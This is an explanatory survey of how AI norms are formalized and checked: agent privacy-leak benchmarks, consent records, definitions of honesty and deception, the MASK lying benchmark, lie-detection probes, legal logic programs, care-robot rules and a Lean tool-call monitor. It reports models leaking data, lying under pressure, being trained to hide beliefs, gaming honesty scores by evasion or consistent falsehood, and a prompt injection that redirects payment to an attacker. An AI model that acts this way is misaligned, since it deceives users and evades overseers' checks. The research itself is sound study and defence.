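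Agents leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4% of tasks (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework). When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the rates rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an agent that protects information in one run may leak it in another.

These rates probably overstate leakage in ordinary use, because the researchers reworded the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing. But the instructions never asked for the protected information. The norms also came from a language model playing different people, so they may not match what real people would object to.

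The agents protected some types of information much better than others:

| Type of information | Average leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Credit card information | 17.1% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

The agents seem to recognize data that is sensitive in almost every setting, but seem to have more trouble with data that is harmless in one setting and inappropriate in another. Contextual integrity is mainly about the second kind.

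As with harm, a test that only counted leaks would favor an agent that does nothing. *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore also measures whether an agent shares the information its task requires. The two goals can conflict. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that agents that are better at completing tasks tend to commit more privacy violations.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable when they see their peers disclose information. This is a problem for any checker that learns its norms from what agents usually do, because each leak would make the next one look more normal.

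### Consent to what an agent has not yet decided

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make $1 million on a retail web platform". The user has agreed to a goal without knowing the steps. A similar problem arises with human agents, and US agency law gives them authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, a standard that someone has to interpret. But GDPR consent must be specific and informed, and the user cannot be informed about a disclosure that the agent has not yet planned.

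Even a small task can spread a user's data across several recipients. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that shares a user's address with one provider while trying to reserve a restaurant table. If the attempt fails, the agent may try other providers and expose different data to each. If the user then withdraws consent, another agent that has not been notified may continue, and some recipients may already have stored the data.

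Several proposals would replace broad permission with a more exact record. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into structured permissions that a program can enforce and an auditor can review. These would cover the tasks an agent may perform and the resources it may use. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right to use an agent on one's own accounts, revocable by the user at any time. This right would not let the agent do anything the user could not.

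For the restaurant booking, a permission record might contain:

- Task: reserve one table for two on Friday evening.
- Data: name and phone number.
- Recipients: restaurants and their booking services.
- Expiry: Friday at 6 p.m., or earlier if the user withdraws permission.
- Other agents: allowed, with the same limits or stricter ones.

Before an agent sends a message, a program can check it against a record of what the user has agreed to share. If the message mentions the user's nut allergy and the record doesn't cover it, the program blocks the message until the user agrees. The user may welcome the choice, but someone who gets 20 such requests a day may start approving them without reading. The record would still list an approval for each disclosure, even though the user's consent was less informed.

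The last item in the record limits the authority one agent can delegate to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this "attenuation", meaning that each agent passes on only part of its own authority. If every agent in a chain follows this rule, the last one cannot have more authority than the user gave the first. The paper also notes that restricting access to resources is easier than restricting everything an agent might do. For example, a program can block a medical file much more easily than it can recognize every message that hints at an illness.

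### When permitted disclosures add up

Checking each message separately does not limit what several messages reveal together. Suppose Maya lets her agent tell her manager when she is unavailable and send her parking receipts to her company's accounts department. The agent tells her manager that she is away every Tuesday from 2 to 4, and the receipts it sends are from a cancer clinic's garage at those times. Anyone at the company who sees both can guess that she is being treated for cancer, which she never agreed to reveal.

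Temporal logic can express a rule against combining disclosures, such as "do not send parking receipts to a company that has ONCE received the calendar". But someone has to anticipate the combination, just as the Census Bureau has to search for tables that together reveal a brewery's data. Differential privacy can limit the total leak without such a search, whether or not people consent, but it relies on randomness, so it doesn't suit the accounts department, which needs the real receipts.

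Maya's consent also does not cover other people. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect information that concerns several people. The rule that Garg, Jia and Datta use handles part of this problem, because it applies to every patient whose information a message contains. If Ames sends Bell a family medical history and neither is treating anyone in the family, each person in it has to consent. But the program applies the rule only to people the sender has tagged. If Ames tags Carol and forgets her brother, the program will not check for his consent.

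## Can honesty be specified formally?

A formal specification of honesty has to separate whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it leads the listener into a false belief. These can differ because a speaker can say something false by honest mistake or mislead people without saying anything false.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, express the first two in logic and add a third property that connects them. For every statement S:

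- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still say false things. For example, a system that believes a broken mirror brings bad luck is honest when it says so. A system that never says anything is both truthful and honest, because it makes no statements that could violate either condition. The formulas for truthfulness, honesty and being undeluded don't mention a listener, so none of them rules out deception.

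### False and misleading statements in law

The federal perjury statute punishes a witness who states under oath "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked if he had ever had one, and Bronston replied that his company once had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

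A jury convicted Samuel Bronston of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in Bronston v. United States (1973). It held that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness meant to mislead, because the lawyer could have exposed the evasion with one more question.

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence federal agencies on loans. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed his bill and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Court held that the law does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One example from the argument was a surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died.

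Fraud law is broader than perjury law. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Bronston, it can punish people who create a false impression from true statements, because they choose and arrange the statements themselves, whereas a lawyer controls the questions at a hearing. In an ordinary civil fraud case, the victim generally must show that the speaker intended to mislead, that the misrepresentation was material (important enough to affect a decision), and that the victim relied on it.

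| Question | Example in US law | What a checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement false? | The loan statute in Thompson | The facts and the context |
| Does the speaker disbelieve it? | Perjury | Also the speaker's beliefs |
| Does it mislead the listener? | Fraud | Also the speaker's aims and the listener's response |

A chatbot's user can ask a follow-up question, as Bronston's questioner could. But a chatbot that writes a summary also chooses which facts to include, and the user may not know what to ask about. The argument for reversing Bronston's perjury conviction is therefore weaker when applied to a chatbot.

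Whether a statement is false can depend on the question it answers. Thompson conceded that "$110,000" would have been a false answer to "did you borrow $269,000?", where $269,000 was the amount on his bill with interest. A program that checks each sentence separately against a list of facts would miss that dependence.

### Deception in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli gave a mathematical definition of deception in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). They use structural causal games, which are causal models like those in the definitions of harm, except that some variables are players' decisions and payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definition into a program. It depends only on how the players behave:

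- Belief: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.
- Intention: an agent intentionally causes an outcome if it would have been willing to switch to some alternative policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- Deception: S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

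In their example, S is an army that is strong with probability 90% and weak with probability 10%. S knows which it is, but T does not. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

Suppose S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone. When S is weak, its payoffs are:

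| S's action | T's response | S's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | No attack | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Retreat | Attack | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Retreat, if T were certain not to attack | No attack | 2 + 1 = 3 |

T believes that S is strong, because T holds back as it would if it had seen a strong army, and T would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. This belief is false. S intends to prevent the attack, because if T were certain not to attack, S would rather retreat. S also does not believe that it is strong, so it deceives T.

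The last condition holds because S would defend whether it saw that it was strong or weak, so under this definition of belief it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can observe it. The definition of deception still works because it requires only that S lack the belief it causes in T.

The definition also covers deception by true statements. If the lawyer questioning Bronston stopped asking because he believed Bronston had never had a personal account, and Bronston answered as he did to make him stop, then Bronston deceived him.

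Sahbane and colleagues trained agents in two small games. Without a safeguard, the agents learned to deceive. When a program checked every possible situation and rejected deceptive policies, they learned the best honest policy. Another safeguard removed one agent's incentive to influence the other. This worked in a game about an army, but in a game where the first agent could score only by giving the second useful information, the first agent learned nothing.

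A program can decide whether a policy is deceptive once someone has written down the game. For a chatbot, that would mean specifying what each user would do if they knew the truth, and which alternative policy to use as the baseline for intention. Checking every situation also becomes impractical quickly, since 40 yes-or-no facts produce more than a trillion possible situations.

### A standard that needs no theory of belief

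Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system should have been able to recognize as such. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system had and what AI systems of its time can do, not on the system's beliefs or intentions.

They give several reasons not to rely on honesty alone. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes. A large system may also have no single speaker. If a company's spokesperson repeats a claim she believes but her colleagues know is false, the company may have lied even though she did not. And if training rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood, a system could satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion".

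This proposal replaces questions about belief with questions about truth and negligence. Some institution has to answer them case by case, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. "Unacceptably likely" and "should have been able" are also standards in the legal sense, so a program cannot apply them until someone chooses a threshold and a reference system.

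The proposal also doesn't rule out statements that are true but misleading, so the surgeon's boast would pass. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its statement to be misleading. If so, a truthful system would have to say so or refuse to answer. This serves as the lawyer's extra question, but the user doesn't have to guess what the system left out. It works only if the system can correctly judge what would mislead people.

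### Comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise

Experimenters usually stand in for a model's belief with the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of 1,500 examples this way, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

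1. The model receives a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. In most examples it also answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it answers two further indirect questions.
2. A judge model, which is an AI model that follows written instructions to classify text, works out which answer each reply gives, if any.
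3. A program compares the answers. If the neutral ones agree with each other but not with the one given under pressure, the program records a lie.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Neither the judge model nor the program checks intent. The prompt writers tried to build intent into the scenarios.

Some of the results, in percentages of examples, were:

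| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no consistent belief | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples when asked once, and lied at least once in 63.0% of examples when asked ten times.

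When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the test results in 83.6% of cases. These findings support the claim that the test measures something like lying, but an error rate of around 14% is too high to judge a single reply with confidence.

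The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can raise its score by evading questions. Llama 3.2 1B scored 86.9% although it gave few honest answers, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. The same problem affected the tests of harm and privacy, where an agent could score well by doing nothing.

Scores on MASK still vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for the Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting its activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The gains were smaller for some types of scenario, such as invented statistics.

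A high MASK score may not predict honesty in other settings. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played the impostor in a game of social deception, and their MASK scores had no significant relationship with how often they won. But 12 models is a small sample, and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

The reply "I do not know the answer" can be honest or a lie, depending on whether the model can answer the question. On Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from several models, Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly this reply to 78 questions it had been able to answer elsewhere and 112 it had not, so a reader could not tell the lies from the honest denials by their wording.

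Researchers use probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question, so that it was a lie after the first kind and honest after the second, and the wording could not explain any difference. The resulting measure separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. They also tested six detectors at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and each caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

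In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked whether lie detectors still work when a model lies because of its training rather than its instructions. They trained 13 models to hide something. One acted as though every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it chose the feminine form "allée". By Ward and colleagues' definition, this is evidence that the model believes the user is a woman, because it acts as though it had observed this.

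The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which chance is 0.5. Three detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of follow-up answers scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A judge model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning.

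Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector is circular. Researchers need to know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method can already find.

Other results conflict on how much different kinds of lies look alike inside a model. *Rift* (2026) reports a largely shared signature of deception across model families, formats and languages. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained for one type of deception ranked among the three best for that type in only 8 of 16 cases. A shared signature would make lies easier to detect, but researchers would still need correctly labeled lies to show that the signature tracks lying rather than something that often accompanies lying.

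The tests divide the work between programs, judge models and people as follows:

| Test | What a program decides | What a judge model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal game | Whether a policy deceives | Nothing | Which game describes the situation |
| Negligent falsehood | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Whether the statement was too likely to be false, and whether the system should have known |
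| MASK | Whether the extracted answers match | Which answer each reply gives | Which scenarios involve an intent to mislead |
| Probe | Whether a score passes a threshold | Sometimes which training examples are lies | What counts as a lie, and where to set the threshold |
| Reading the model's reasoning | Whether the judge's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 | How confident it is that the model lied | The judge's instructions and the threshold |

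### Is a model lying when it plays a role?

One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The reply assured the president that the documents were safe, but also described the agent's posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. MASK would count the reply as a lie. An actor who says the same line on stage isn't lying, because he doesn't expect the audience to believe it.

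Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than real prompts from software developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. The questions may have prompted these answers, so the results do not prove that the models had treated the scenarios as fiction from the start.

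The opposite problem arises if a prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a test that measures the model's belief in a neutral conversation would still classify the statement as a lie.

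von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid this question by stipulating whose belief counts. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant. A model that plays a flat-earther therefore lies when it says the Earth is flat. They defend this choice on safety grounds, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. But it also makes every fictional villain a liar. The causal-game definition depends on the listener instead, so a user who asked for the flat-earther has not been deceived, while one who doesn't know that the chatbot is playing a role may have been.

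They then tested eight earlier probes on true and false answers from 15 such characters. They scored each probe by how well it ranked true answers above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe scored 0.90 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. Its score fell to 0.33 when the true and false answers were both given under the same character's instructions, so it had probably relied on something other than truth.

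A further test suggests that most of the probes were tracking whether an answer followed instructions rather than whether it was correct. The researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which has the right brackets but is wrong. On such questions, seven of the probes scored below 0.4, meaning they mostly ranked the wrong answers that followed the instruction higher. The eighth scored well here but ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests.

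von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.0 on the brackets test. But they had designed its training to remove this particular confusion, and they expect that others remain.

### True statements that mislead together

Suppose a phone company's chatbot has the results of ten independent tests, and the company's phone beat its rival in three of them. A customer asks how the two phones compare. The chatbot accurately describes the three wins and does not mention the seven losses.

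The chatbot is truthful and honest by the formulas above, because every sentence is true and matches what it would say elsewhere. MASK would not detect the problem either, because Ren and colleagues deliberately left out lies of omission. The causal-game definition can detect it if the customer now acts as though the company's phone were better and the chatbot chose the three results for that purpose. A program could confirm this only with a model of how the customer would have reacted to all ten results.

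An answer made up of true statements contains no false ones, but it can still deceive even if none of its statements would be deceptive alone. Each of the three results, for example, could be a fair answer to a narrower question. A truthfulness standard that tolerates some doubt also becomes weaker as answers get longer. If an answer contains 20 independent statements and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%.

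### A model with no stable belief

Suppose a model says that two medicines are safe to combine in half of its neutral answers and unsafe in the other half. It then tells a patient that they are safe, which is false. The definitions disagree about what it has done:

- By the logical formula for honesty, it is dishonest, because it stated something it does not believe.
- By MASK's rules, it did not lie, because it has no consistent belief to contradict.
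- In a causal game, it deceived the patient if it intended to influence what the patient did and the patient believed it.
- By the negligent-falsehood standard, it did wrong if a system of its time should have known better.

The last verdict is probably the most useful for the patient, because the danger is the same whether or not the model has a belief.

### A model trained to pass the test

MASK checks whether two of a model's answers contradict each other, so a developer could raise the model's honesty score by training it to tell the same falsehood in both settings. This is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described, or at least it looks the same from outside. The benchmark's separate accuracy score would reveal the falsehoods, but only on questions whose answers the testers already know.

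Training can also lower the lie rate by making a model less coherent. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a training method that halved how often two models lied on held-out MASK questions. Another version also produced low lie rates on one of the models, QwQ, but under pressure, 32% of QwQ's reasoning never finished and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up. The researchers noticed these failures because they looked beyond the lie rate, which is only a proxy for honesty.

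Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, not even the models trained to lie, on which the detectors scored low. Their results therefore do not show that probes are harder to fool, though they might seem so because they do not rely on the model's statements.

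## How are written rules turned into code that checks AI behavior?

Programmers translated statutes into code long before anyone needed rules for AI agents. An early example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The Act defines who is a British citizen. The researchers chose it partly because it was so new that no court decisions had complicated it yet.

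Under section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled in the UK at the time of the birth. The Prolog version of this rule consists of a conclusion, "x is a British citizen", and a list of conditions. To check whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion and works backward through the conditions. If a fact is missing, such as Peter's place of birth, the program prompts the user for it. It can also list the rules that led to its answer.

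The translation took trial and error. The first version recorded only whether someone was a citizen, but section 1(3) applies to people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program also had to record which subsection made someone a citizen. Another section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry later, so "parent" had to become "parent on a given date" in every rule that used the word. Sergot and colleagues conclude that a program can rigorously derive what follows from its rules, but there is no equally rigorous way to show that those rules match the Act.

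"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" does not formalize vague conditions such as "good character". Its program can instead give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

### Defaults and exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Ordinary logic can't represent this directly, because new facts never cancel earlier conclusions in it, as they often do in law. Under the Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are later identified and neither qualifies, a program applying the Act has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen.

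Prolog can handle most exceptions through "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. The program applies the general rule unless it can prove that an exception holds.

This method gives the wrong answer for the abandoned baby. The exception applies if the parents do not qualify. When nobody knows who they are, the program cannot prove that they qualify, so it treats them as not qualifying and denies the child citizenship, the opposite of what the Act is meant to do. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by having the program consider the exception only when both parents' identities are known.

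*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language built around defaults and exceptions, meant for laws that leave little to judgment, such as tax and benefit law. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude the profit on a home sale from their taxable income if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph of the section caps the exclusion at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions.

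If a programmer wrote both caps as plain statements, they would contradict each other for such a couple. In Catala, the programmer marks the second as an exception to the first. The program then chooses a value as follows:

1. If exactly one exception applies, it uses that exception's value.
2. If no exception applies and the general rule's condition holds, it uses the general value.
3. If two or more exceptions apply and none has priority, it stops and reports an error.

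A single person with a $400,000 profit can therefore exclude $250,000 and pays tax on the rest, while a qualifying couple can exclude all of it. An error in the third case means either the programmer made a mistake or the law contradicts itself.

Catala programmers work alongside a lawyer and put the code for each paragraph directly below the legal text. For section 121, they had to decide whether "2 years" means 730 days and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap. A tax regulation answered the first question, and they concluded that the periods need not overlap. Choices like these are one reason programmers can code the same law differently.

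Merigoux and colleagues also found a bug in the official software for French family benefits. By March 2026 the Catala project had completed trial versions with the French family benefits fund and the tax authority, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

### Rules for a care robot

A tax program receives dates and amounts from a form. A robot has to obtain many of the facts itself, and its rules have to cover what it should do and how quickly. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process for writing such rules, which they call SLEEC rules after the initials of the five kinds of norm. It has five stages:

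1. Engineers list what the robot can detect and do.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Programs check the rules for conflicts and other flaws.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot.
5. A program checks whether the robot's design follows the rules.

If the team cannot complete a stage, even after going back to an earlier one, it should not deploy the robot.

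Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In the second stage, the team started from the principle of autonomy, chose the user's assent as a practical stand-in for it, and linked assent to the robot's voice recognition. The resulting rule covers what the robot does if the user falls. In plain words, the first version and the corrected one are:

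| Part of the rule | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| When | A person is on the floor | A person is on the floor |
| Then | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | Call emergency support within 4 minutes |
| Unless | The person does not assent | The person does not assent and is responsive |
| In that case | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |

The first version conflicts with another rule, which requires the robot to call within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. A model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of events, can find this conflict automatically.

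Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to 1 minute. After that minute, though, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes when there is no fire. The team could instead keep the longer ban and lift it only when there is smoke. The model checker can confirm that either version removes the conflict, but people have to decide which one respects the user more.

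The other flaw is more dangerous. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the first version forbids the robot to call for help when the user may need it most. A second tool finds this flaw by checking whether the rules still allow the robot to serve its purpose. The corrected version requires assent only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new way to tell, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user answers.

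In the fifth stage, a verification tool examines a model of the robot's design. In one example, engineers had mistakenly designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot did not call for help until after the 4-minute deadline.

Lawyers and ethicists may find such sequences hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to explain the conflicts and suggest corrections. In a trial, experts in law, ethics and psychology corrected all four flawed rules within 25 minutes with the tool, but only two without it. Only two small groups took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

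### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic rules often concern the order and timing of events, so temporal logic is a natural way to write them. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translated rules for dual carriageways and tested them on a public dataset. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), temporal logic can also measure how close a car came to breaking a rule. Some planning methods relax less important rules when a car cannot follow them all, so it might cross a solid line to avoid a child.

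Translating a traffic rule can remove some of its flexibility. German law requires drivers to "generally" keep enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks the driving decisions of a language model, replaces "enough distance" with a formula based on speed, braking and reaction time, much like the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formula omits the exceptions that the word "generally" allows.

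Exceptional situations are also hard to detect. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). A rule against entering a closed road is easy to write:

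ALWAYS (closed(road) → NOT enters(road)).

Whatever went wrong, this formula could have helped Waymo's cars only if they had recognized the closure from cones, signs or parked patrol cars. A program that uses negation as failure would also, by default, treat a road as open unless it could prove that the road was closed. The opposite default would make a car stop unless it could prove that the road was open, which could be dangerous on a freeway.

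### Checking an agent's actions before they run

A software agent usually acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund this order". A monitor can intercept each call and check it against a formal policy before it runs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a monitor of this kind in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

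- At least one permission covers the call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No prohibition applies.
- The monitor can evaluate the relevant rules without an error, so missing data never counts as permission.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, but text that the agent retrieves contains a hidden instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The monitor blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed this exchange and the card is not on the customer's account. It takes these facts from the store's database and a separate confirmation screen, so an attacker can't satisfy the policy by writing that the customer has agreed.

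Sankar and colleagues proved that the monitor allows a call only if the policy permits it. Lean checks this proof once, when it builds the policy, so the monitor does not need a new proof for each call. They then tested agents running on five small and medium-sized Qwen models, first on customer-service tasks and then on a benchmark of attacks:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
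|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran in customer-service tasks | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Harmless tasks completed on the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero follows from the design, since the policy defines which calls are forbidden. The small drop in completed customer-service tasks is more informative, because it suggests that the policy rarely interfered with legitimate work. The monitor reported which rule the agents had broken, and some then met the requirement and tried again.

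On the attack benchmark, most harmless tasks failed because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read data. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changing data, the completion rate stayed at about 75%, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

The monitor doesn't check what an agent writes to the user, so attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the monitor. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that simple formal checks can enforce many safety requirements for agents, but some still need a model's judgment.

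### Can language models translate the rules?

Writing policies by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask language models for a first draft. Language models drafted the policies for the Lean monitor, and people then corrected them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated more of the work. They started with an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of the rules. They had a language model translate the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and a judge model compared it with the original text.

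They then replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary medical-records tasks. In one setup, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and in another, 79 of 84. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones, but it could also mean that the rules are too strict to be useful. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the agents in the recordings couldn't respond to a block, for example by asking for confirmation.

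Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured accuracy more directly. They gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement that might follow from the clause, contradict it or do neither. Each model translated both texts into logic. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true, then determined which relationship held. The researchers also asked each model to classify the pair from the same formulas without the solver.

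| Model that translated the text | Accuracy when the solver answered | Accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 58.6% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time. The models did better than the solver, but they often presented an answer as the result of formal reasoning when the solver, given the same formulas, could prove neither that the statement followed from the clause nor that it contradicted it. The rate of such answers ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. A user who trusted these answers as a solver's output would be relying on the model's informal judgment.

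Some translations added rules that the contract did not contain. One clause required the parties only to return materials on request, but the model added permissions and obligations that would outlast the contract. Other translations left out an assumption that a lawyer would take for granted. One agreement covered information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would probably take this to include spoken information, but that follows logically only if the translation also states that speaking is a form of disclosure.

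Stronger models released since then will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but they will still need guidance on which unstated assumptions they may add, and people disagree about that. Two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the clause or needed a further assumption.

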